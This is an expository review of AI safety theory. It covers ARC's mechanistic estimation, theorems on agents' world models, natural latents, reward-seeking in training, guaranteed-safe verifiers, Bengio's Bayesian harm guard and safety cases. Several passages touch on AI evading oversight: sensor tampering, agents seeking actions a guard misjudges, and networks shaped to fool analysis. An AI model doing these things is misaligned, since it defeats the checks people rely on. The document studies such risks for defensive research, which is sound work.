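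ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise conjecture. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator's output never depends on assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones.

ARC believes the principle because large surprises have causes. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Over $2^{100}$ inputs, a gap that size can't be luck. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would then list those ten bits, and the estimator would check the 1,024 cases.

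### Counting prime factors

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by its researcher Michael Winer, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimate with a question about numbers. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. For example, $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ has three, so $\lambda(12) = -1$. We want the average over all numbers up to $2^{30}$, which is about a billion:

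$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i)$$

Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find that 480 have an even number of factors and 520 an odd number. The sampling estimate of $S$ is $-40/1{,}000 = -0.04$.

The mechanistic estimate assumes that $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common and that knowing the value at one number doesn't help predict the value at another. It therefore starts at 0, and each number we check changes it only by that number's own share of the sum. After we check 1,000 numbers, the estimate is $-40/2^{30}$, or about $-0.00000004$.

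If the values behave like a billion independent coin tosses, their true average is typically about $1/\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or 0.00003, from 0. The mechanistic estimate is then off by about that much, while the average of 1,000 samples is typically off by 0.03, a thousand times more.

If the assumptions were false, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. Mathematicians proved long ago that the average tends to 0. In June 2026, Winer could say only that the second assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) reports that a proof of the hypothesis has since passed verification. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the values up to $N$ grows hardly faster than $\sqrt{N}$. That doesn't make the values independent, but it is the part of independence that this estimate relies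 on.

When such an assumption fails, ARC expects there to be a reason that could be added to the explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this belief the "no coincidence principle". ARC has also conjectured a computational version, and *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a setting for testing it. The paper proves that wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. A striking pattern in the outputs of a network that meets this condition would therefore need an explanation.

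### The average output of a random network

ARC's clearest success so far is an algorithm from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It estimates the average output of a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) when the inputs are independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. An MLP is a simple neural network made of layers of $n$ units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to it, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights are random, as they are before training.

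The algorithm never runs the network on an input. It works out how the values in each layer are distributed:

1. At the start, every input has mean 0 and variance 1, and none are correlated.
2. An exact rule gives the means and variances of the weighted sums. For example, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ has mean 0 and variance $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$.
3. A formula gives the average after the unit applies its function. For ReLU and the sum above, it is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. (A thousand samples would typically miss this by about 0.02.)
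4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer until it reaches the output.

After the first layer, the values no longer follow a normal distribution, so errors would build up if the algorithm tracked only means and covariances. It therefore also tracks higher *cumulants*. Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. In a wide random network the higher cumulants are small, and tracking them up to order $K$ leaves a squared error of roughly $1/n^K$.

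Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations, for a total of about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations. The theorem assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomials in place of ReLU, and an $\varepsilon$ of at most about $1/n$. It bounds the average error over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

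The algorithm did well with ReLU too. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize the code for the hardware.

The gains were largest for rare events. Drawing $N$ samples gives almost no information about events with probability far below $1/N$. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ to within 30%, using about as much computation as sampling. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators for several other random problems.

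Trained networks are much harder. Training can make particular high-order patterns important, and the algorithm leaves most of these out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on a 432-weight model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models. ARC researchers had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models. One of them explains in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using the models' internals beat plain sampling. However, the best methods that treated the models as black boxes did better still.

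Wu and colleagues' algorithm applies ordinary probability theory, since the inputs and weights are random. ARC's wider programme would extend probability theory by also assigning expected values to fixed mathematical facts, such as whether a particular number has an even number of prime factors.

### The missing parts of ARC's plan

ARC hopes to watch a network's training, record structure as it forms, use the record to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the network to make that estimate smaller. Winer's post goes through what this would require:

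- *Estimators for many kinds of network.* ARC has one for random MLPs with a fixed number of layers. It still needs one for transformers, the architecture behind language models.
- *A way to turn structure into explanations.* ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It wants to build the explanation during training because most cryptographers believe that a finished program can hide its workings from any efficient analysis.
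- *A way to handle real inputs.* No formula describes what people ask a chatbot. ARC would learn this from samples and keep the mechanistic analysis for the network, since training may have shaped the network to fool us, while nature has no such history. It has spent very little time on the details.
- *Something to align to.* The plan needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes. Winer considers this the most neglected part.
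- *A way to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons.* This part is optional, and nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher argued that a program with a limited budget for finding explanations must decide which features of a network are worth explaining, and that nobody knew how to do this. Someone on ARC's side later replied that the plan had become more concrete and no longer seemed to require solving this problem.

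Christiano returned in 2026 to run ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as two bets. He thinks the first, that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within a year.

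### What a competent agent must know

We can also learn something about a system from its behaviour, without reading its weights. A thermostat keeps a room warm only while it controls a heater. If we connect it to an air conditioner instead, it will cool the room more and more as the temperature drops. An agent that kept succeeding after every such change would need to know what each part of its surroundings does.

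Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this idea into a theorem in 2024. Levine explains the theorem with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. Suppose treatment B cures half of all patients, while treatment A works only for patients with a certain gene. We vary the share of patients with the gene, tell the agent the share, and watch which treatment it picks. If it switches from B to A when the share reaches 62.5%, it must expect the two treatments to do equally well at that point, so it acts as if A cures $0.5/0.625 = 80\%$ of the patients with the gene.

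By repeating this trick, one can recover a *causal model*, which records what influences what and how strongly. If the agent always chooses optimally, the recovered model is exactly right for everything that affects the agent's score. If the agent falls short by at most $\delta$, the error in the model grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The theorem has demanding conditions:

- We know what the agent is trying to achieve.
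- The agent performs well under every one of a large family of changes, including changes that hide some of its observations, and knows which change is in force.
- Its decision affects its score directly, without altering the rest of the environment.
- We can ask it unlimited questions and get its exact policy each time. (Levine lists a version with a limited number of experiments as an open problem.)

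Without the first condition, the method fails even in principle. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home may believe it won't rain, or may not mind getting wet.

In 2025 Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. The agent must see the whole state of its environment and follow a policy with no randomness. On every goal in a large family, its chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction, possibly a small one, of the best possible chance. An algorithm can then work out from the policy alone how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

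One way to estimate how often an action succeeds is to have the agent choose between goals. Suppose a robot will try a stiff door $n$ times, and must first choose between the goals "it opens at most $r$ times" and "it opens more than $r$ times". The value of $r$ at which the robot changes its choice, divided by $n$, is an estimate of how often the door opens. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using goals with 100 times as many tries makes the error a tenth as large.

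Real agents see only part of their surroundings and do badly on some tasks. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, describes results that allow for both, because they require only a good average over a set of test tasks. Suppose two equally common situations look identical now, but an event will follow with probability 90% in one and 10% in the other, depending on what happened earlier. The agent bets a dollar at even odds on whether the event will follow. If it remembers what happened earlier, it can gain an average of 80 cents a round. If it doesn't, it has to bet the same way in both situations and gains nothing on average. An agent that averages 72 cents can therefore be confusing the two situations at most a tenth of the time.

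Nayebi's results show that a capable agent must retain certain information, but none of these theorems shows where a network stores it or in what form. Levine points out that the agent in the 2024 theorem need not represent the causal model internally. A huge table listing the best choice for every possible change would pass the test, and we could extract the same model from it. The theorems also don't cover abilities that the tasks don't test. Nayebi notes that success on one-step goals doesn't require a model of the world, since a thermostat can achieve such a goal with a simple rule.

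All three results apply standard probability and decision theory. They assume an agent that is separate from its environment, so they don't address the problems of an embedded agent.

### When two models share a concept

Even a perfect copy of an agent's world model might not help us tell the agent what we want. In MIRI's example of the diamond-making computer, the difficulty was finding "diamond" in a model that may divide the world quite differently from ours. John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of *natural latents* gives conditions under which the concepts in two models must correspond.

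A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the observations. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know $\Lambda$, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

For example, the text shared by two copies of the same newspaper is a natural latent, because it meets both conditions. We can read the text from either copy, and once we know it, the smudges on one copy don't help us predict the smudges on the other.

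Suppose two models make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a natural latent, $\Lambda$ in one and $\Lambda'$ in the other.

1. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know $\Lambda'$.
2. By redundancy, we can calculate $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ or from $X_2$, and the two answers always agree.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. So once we know $\Lambda'$, only one value of $\Lambda$ is possible.
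4. The same argument works in the other direction. Each latent therefore determines the other, and we can translate between them.

Levine notes that the conditions still work when they hold only approximately, which matters because they rarely hold exactly.

The arrangement of atoms in a diamond is a plausible natural latent. A chemist can discover it from either half of the stone, and given the arrangement, the random motion of atoms at one end reveals little about the other end. If a quantum model made the same predictions about the two halves and had a natural latent of its own, that latent would have to match the chemist's. This is progress on a problem that MIRI said nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and someone would still have to find the matching variable among a network's weights. The two models must also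 agree in their predictions, which is doubtful if one of them contains physics we don't know. And some things people care about may not be natural latents.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* approaches the same question by asking how an agent's concepts form from what it predicts. Roughly, good concepts organize information like a well-kept filing cabinet, so that answering a question requires looking at only the relevant parts. The hope is that any two good ways of organizing the same information will use matching concepts.

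Both theories apply ordinary probability without changing its rules for belief. They add a definition of a shared concept, which the classical theory lacks because it takes the variables as given.

### Why traits spread during training

A network may understand diamonds perfectly without having the goal of making them. Levine thinks it would be an important advance to have a theory that could predict, from an agent's training, what the agent will in effect try to achieve. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study part of this problem, the conditions under which reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking. A reward-seeking agent works out what will earn reward and does that. The paper's hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

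Arithmetic shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose reward-seeking starts out a thousand times weaker than the habits that suit only one environment, and each training step makes every strategy that would have succeeded 1% stronger. After 2,000 steps in a single environment, reward-seeking is still a thousand times weaker, because both have grown by the same factor. If the steps are split evenly between two environments, each local habit grows for only 1,000 steps while reward-seeking grows for all 2,000. Reward-seeking gains a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, over each habit and ends up about 21 times stronger. Sufficiently varied training can therefore make up for a weak start in the toy model too.

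Real training differs from this arithmetic because it reinforces only what the network tries. A strategy that appears in 99% of attempts gets far more chances to be reinforced than one that appears in 1%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to study how a network's earlier training affects the outcome. A rare strategy may therefore take a long time to spread, even if it would work everywhere.

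This research applies probability theory to training methods that engineers already use, so it is much closer to machine learning than most of MIRI's theory was. But to make a forecast for a real network, researchers would have to know which strategies it contains before training and how often it uses each one, whereas in a toy model they choose these themselves.

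## Guarantees from the existing tools (2024–2026)

Engineers can check each of a neural network's outputs before it takes effect, even if nobody can forecast everything the network will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for making AI safe this way, using probability, logic and program verification largely in their existing form. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Joseph Halpern, who built the counterexample to Cox's theorem.

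Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. ChatGPT went through months of detailed testing, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later helped to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. (Better materials and inspections probably helped too.)

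### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A *guaranteed safe* AI system comes with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

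Suppose an AI drives a warehouse cart at 2 metres per second towards a line on the floor, and people work behind the line. Every half-second, the AI proposes to keep going or to brake for good. In the world model, the brakes slow the cart by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The specification is that the cart never crosses the line. The verifier allows "keep going" only if the line is at least 3 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes.

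1. Suppose the line is at least 2 metres away when the AI makes a proposal.
2. If it is less than 3 metres away, the verifier brakes, and the cart stops within 2 metres.
3. If it is 3 metres away or more, the cart travels at most 1 metre before the next proposal, so the line is then still at least 2 metres away.
4. By induction, a cart that starts at least 2 metres from the line never crosses it.

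The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it would hold even for an AI trained to hit people. But it assumes the brakes have a certain strength. If somebody mops the floor and the brakes become half as strong, the cart needs 4 metres to stop and may cross the line. The theorem is still true of the world model, but the model no longer describes the warehouse accurately.

The designers could allow for this by including every braking strength between the two values, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier would then have to require braking whenever the line is less than 5 metres away. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person in the same way, as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier checks. These sets work much like the credal sets of infra-Bayesianism and have the same drawback. If a set covers everything a person might do, the verifier may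 have to forbid most useful actions.

Errors in the world model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in practice with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The cart's AI makes 7,200 proposals an hour, so if the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong on each, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for an hour is only about 49%.

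The specification can be harder to write than the world model. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for that measure. Designers could try to learn the specification from human choices, but different sets of preferences may fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do.

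Supporters of safety proofs based on world models have three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the verifier gives a weaker guarantee where the model is less reliable. Second, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets regulators and the public challenge them. Third, an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible wherever that danger exists. The third reply is weaker, because such a model could exist inside a neural network in a form that nobody can read or prove anything about. A safety proof also has to cover every action the verifier might allow, while a plan has to work only in the circumstances its maker expects.

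### Proofs that a computer can check

Verification used to be the part that took the most work, and AI has greatly reduced that work. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it, so people don't have to trust or understand the AI that found the proof.

AI systems can now find very hard proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean. In December Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that a formal version of this proof had passed computer checks.

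The same ability is useful for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Verification on this scale would once have taken experts years.

Verified software can also be secure in practice. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites HACMS, an earlier US defence programme that put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers. Classical logic was an adequate foundation here in the most demanding sense, because it provided guarantees about systems that people had built.

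A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Those two checks are enough for a mathematical theorem, but a theorem about software also relies on a model of the machine that runs it. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. For example, rapidly accessing one row of a memory chip can change bits in the neighbouring rows, which a model of ideal memory rules out.

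The gap between model and world is wider for systems that act on people, economies or living things. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that a proof about an AI's behaviour in the physical world would at best cover a rough approximation of that world, for a short time. Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough, because we also need sufficiently detailed knowledge of the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this, and note that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic unless we also knew a great deal about human cells. They would infer such facts from data and allow for the remaining uncertainty, but the result could be no more reliable than the inference.

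### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple directed the programme at first, and work began in 2024. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The agency hoped for guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

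The plan has changed a great deal since then. ARIA had intended to fund a team, chosen by competition, to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper, but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, although the existing projects, including one modelling pharmaceutical supply chains, will finish.

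Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, also gives a political reason. The original plan needed governments and companies to agree that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, and Ammann thinks this is now less likely to happen in time. The programme ends in late 2027. As of November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

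In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple says it is now too late for this approach to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligence. He had estimated in 2022 that the work would take five to ten years. He still thinks it is technically possible to keep a superintelligent system in a secure container and have it solve problems that have exactly one correct answer. The system could then refuse to answer, but it couldn't choose among answers to serve a hidden purpose. He estimates that such tasks produce 5% to 12% of GDP, so everyone would have to give up most of what an unrestricted system could do.

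Nobody has yet built a gatekeeper for a powerful general-purpose AI, so these changes don't show that the method fails. But the programme has moved towards software, where world models are most accurate and specifications are easiest to write. Ammann expects that people will increasingly have to examine the specifications and assumptions as AI systems do more of the proving. The programme is developing tools to help them.

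### Blocking an action when a plausible theory predicts harm

If we don't know which world model is correct, we can use Bayes' rule to weigh many models at once. *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must choose between two doors. Two theories fit the robot's observations equally well. According to the first, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. According to the second, it gets cake on the left and nothing happens on the right.

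If the robot picks one theory at random and acts on it, there is a 25% chance that people die, because half the time it picks the second theory and goes left, and half of those times the first theory is true. If it considers both theories, it can go right and avoid the danger.

Real data may fit an enormous number of theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guard that works as follows:

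1. Give every theory a prior probability, and update it on the data by Bayes' rule.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. For each proposed action, find the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.
4. Block the action if that probability is above a chosen threshold.

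Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they give an action a 0%, 0.1% and 60% chance of harm, respectively. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 0.6%. A guard that blocks actions only when this average exceeds 1% would allow this one. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the new guard keeps all three theories and blocks the action.

Let $\delta$ be the risk of failure we are willing to accept. Bengio and colleagues proved that if

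$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{prior probability of the true theory}),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guard never discards the true theory. The real chance of harm is then never higher than the guard's estimate, however long the system runs. This holds because misleading evidence is rare if the theory is true. On average, the reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises, so the chance that the probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Unlike the theorems about logical inductors, this guarantee applies from the first step.

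The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, which is the realizability assumption again. If the true theory is missing, every theory the guard keeps may be wrong about the danger. Even if it is on the list, the designers don't generally know its prior probability, so they can't tell whether $\alpha$ is small enough.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features raise the payout. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start, and the true pattern is always among them.

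With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as a guard that used the average. The theorem is sound, but for it to guarantee 99% confidence in this game, $\alpha$ has to be below about one in 100,000, where the guard blocks nearly everything and the agent loses most of its usefulness.

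Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk very well. If each pull of an arm has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%. This is why a guard that knew the true pattern still allowed many explosions with a limit of 10% per pull.

The method offers some protection against an AI that tampers with its sensors. One theory might predict when harm *occurs*, and another when the sensors *record* harm. While the sensors work, both theories make the same predictions, so data from that period cannot distinguish them. A guard that used only the more probable theory might use the wrong one. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guard will very probably keep both. If tampering is harm under the true theory, the guard can then block the first attempt at tampering.

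The second major assumption is that somebody can calculate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to estimate them, and they list the effect of the networks' errors as an open problem. An agent that searches for actions the guard will approve may find the ones whose danger the guard underestimates. Another open problem is whether partial explanations would be enough, without a theory that describes the whole world correctly. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses have a similar purpose.

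In the 2023 talk, Bengio also suggested building an "AI pure scientist", which would propose theories to explain data but wouldn't act in the world. He thought this would be useful but incomplete, because defending against harmful AI agents would probably require other agents. He later developed the idea under the name Scientist AI, and in 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. Such a system could supply the guard's theories, but its guarantees would still depend on the same two assumptions.

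### Safety cases and the system boundary

Proofs and probability bounds alone rarely show whether a system is safe enough to use. Engineers in safety-critical industries combine them with other evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

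*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI system trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. It rests on four claims:

- The system has become good at debating.
- Being good at debating means that it is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest while in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

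A theorem about the debate game might support the second claim. The others depend on how a particular system was trained and where people use it, so they need evidence from experiments and monitoring. The sketch identifies open research problems that people would have to solve before the argument could be convincing.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that anyone who applies established safety engineering methods to advanced AI immediately runs into the scientific problems that agent foundations researchers study. Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, disagrees with some people who are relatively optimistic about AI and think these methods will be enough.

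Safety assurance starts when the designers draw a *system boundary* between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, the safety case will miss some risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they will have to deal with risks they can't control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate and decide what counts as harm.

For the warehouse cart, the boundary could contain the AI, the verifier, the motor and the brakes. For an AI agent with internet access, it is much less clear whether the system includes the programs the agent writes, the copies of itself that it starts, or the people who follow its advice. Bird and Layzell's evolved radio showed that a search process can also use something outside the boundary its designers had in mind. The operating conditions are also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI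 will itself create new situations, so designers should assume that conditions will change.

This is a serious objection to applying ordinary safety cases to general-purpose agents. It matters much less for a firewall, whose designers can list its inputs and outputs. A finished theory of embedded agents would not necessarily settle where to draw the boundary. Engineers already draw boundaries by judgement and redraw them after accidents, and they might do the same for AI if the early accidents are small.

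### Cryptography as a model

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, hopes to make AI safety more like cryptography. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to start it. Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

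Early codes were ad hoc, and their designers patched them when someone broke them. Modern cryptographers first define what security means, then build a method and prove that it meets the definition under stated assumptions. For example, a digital signature scheme is secure if nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The proof might assume that no attacker can solve a certain mathematical problem in practice. RESI points out that such methods have survived decades of attacks and huge increases in computing power. It calls for equally precise definitions for AI safety, along with proofs of what is impossible.

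Cryptography is encouraging because its founders needed only a limit on how much an attacker can compute, not a complete theory of intelligent attackers. But it is an unusually favourable case. A program can recognise a forged signature because it is a mathematical object, whereas nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI's plan will harm people.

Even in cryptography, attackers have used methods that the original definitions didn't consider, such as working out secret keys by measuring how long a computer takes to use them. Cryptographers responded with broader definitions that cover some of these leaks. AI researchers could improve their definitions in the same way, but only if people can recover from the failures that reveal what is missing.

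## How AI systems built without the missing theory behave (2025–2026)

No developer has built a leading AI system on the theory that MIRI thought was missing. Today's language models are neural networks trained first to predict text and then, through reinforcement learning, to score well on tasks. Nobody gives them a rule for logical uncertainty or chooses a decision theory for them, so they are a good test of how far engineers can get without either.

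In 2015 Soares predicted that people could build useful systems without the missing theory but would find it harder to make them highly reliable. To test this prediction, we have to look at capability and reliability separately and ask why each failure happened. A failure supports the prediction only if the missing theory would have helped to prevent it. A badly chosen training goal, for example, can make a system fail even if its designers have all the theory they need.

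### Capability without the theory

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent's capability by its *time horizon*, which is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR estimates the expert's time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

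The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler reran METR's earlier analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a large systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

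This is strong evidence that engineers didn't need the missing theory to build very capable systems, as Soares had expected. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because an agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon made task-ending mistakes at a constant rate, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

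AI systems may be less reliable on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, so this difference isn't by itself evidence of a missing theory.

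### Forecasts that a trader could exploit

The Dutch book argument suggests a way to test a forecaster before anyone knows the answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked language models separately for the probabilities of logically related events, then calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. If a model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the guaranteed profit in dollars, under their market rules, is

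$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

The profit is zero when $p + q = 1$. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about one cent, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01 the total is also wrong by 0.1, but the profit is nearly six cents because the formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

They used ten checks and tested most models on 5,000 sets of questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed often:

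| Rule | Failures, prediction-market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no likelier than its consequences | 27% | 18% |
| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 41% | 66% |

Models that less often broke the rule in the last row tended to forecast more accurately. On the market questions, the correlation between violations of this rule and forecasting error was 0.92. Violations of other rules predicted error poorly; for negation, the correlation on the news questions was −0.36.

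Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts by replacing them with the trader's consistent prices. For example, 0.5 and 0.6 become about 0.45 and 0.55. This made a model more consistent on the rule they targeted but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. A forecaster can pass the first two checks in the table by answering 50% to everything.

A theory of logical uncertainty would not have prevented most of these failures. Classical probability already gives the exact rules, and recognising that two questions are opposites takes very little logic. The missing theory would matter more for events whose connection takes a long time to work out. The models date from 2024, so the failure rates may not apply to current models.

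### Why guessing pays

A forecaster can also be consistent but badly calibrated. Language models are known for stating falsehoods confidently, or *hallucinating*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how developers train and grade them.

Part of the problem begins when a model learns to predict text. Suppose it has to complete the sentence "She was born on" for a stranger whose birthday it doesn't know. It should give each date a probability of about 1/365, but if it writes a date drawn from those probabilities, the date will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves lower limits on how often a model that predicts text well must make up facts in this way, even under ideal conditions. Later training can reduce the rate, but it makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

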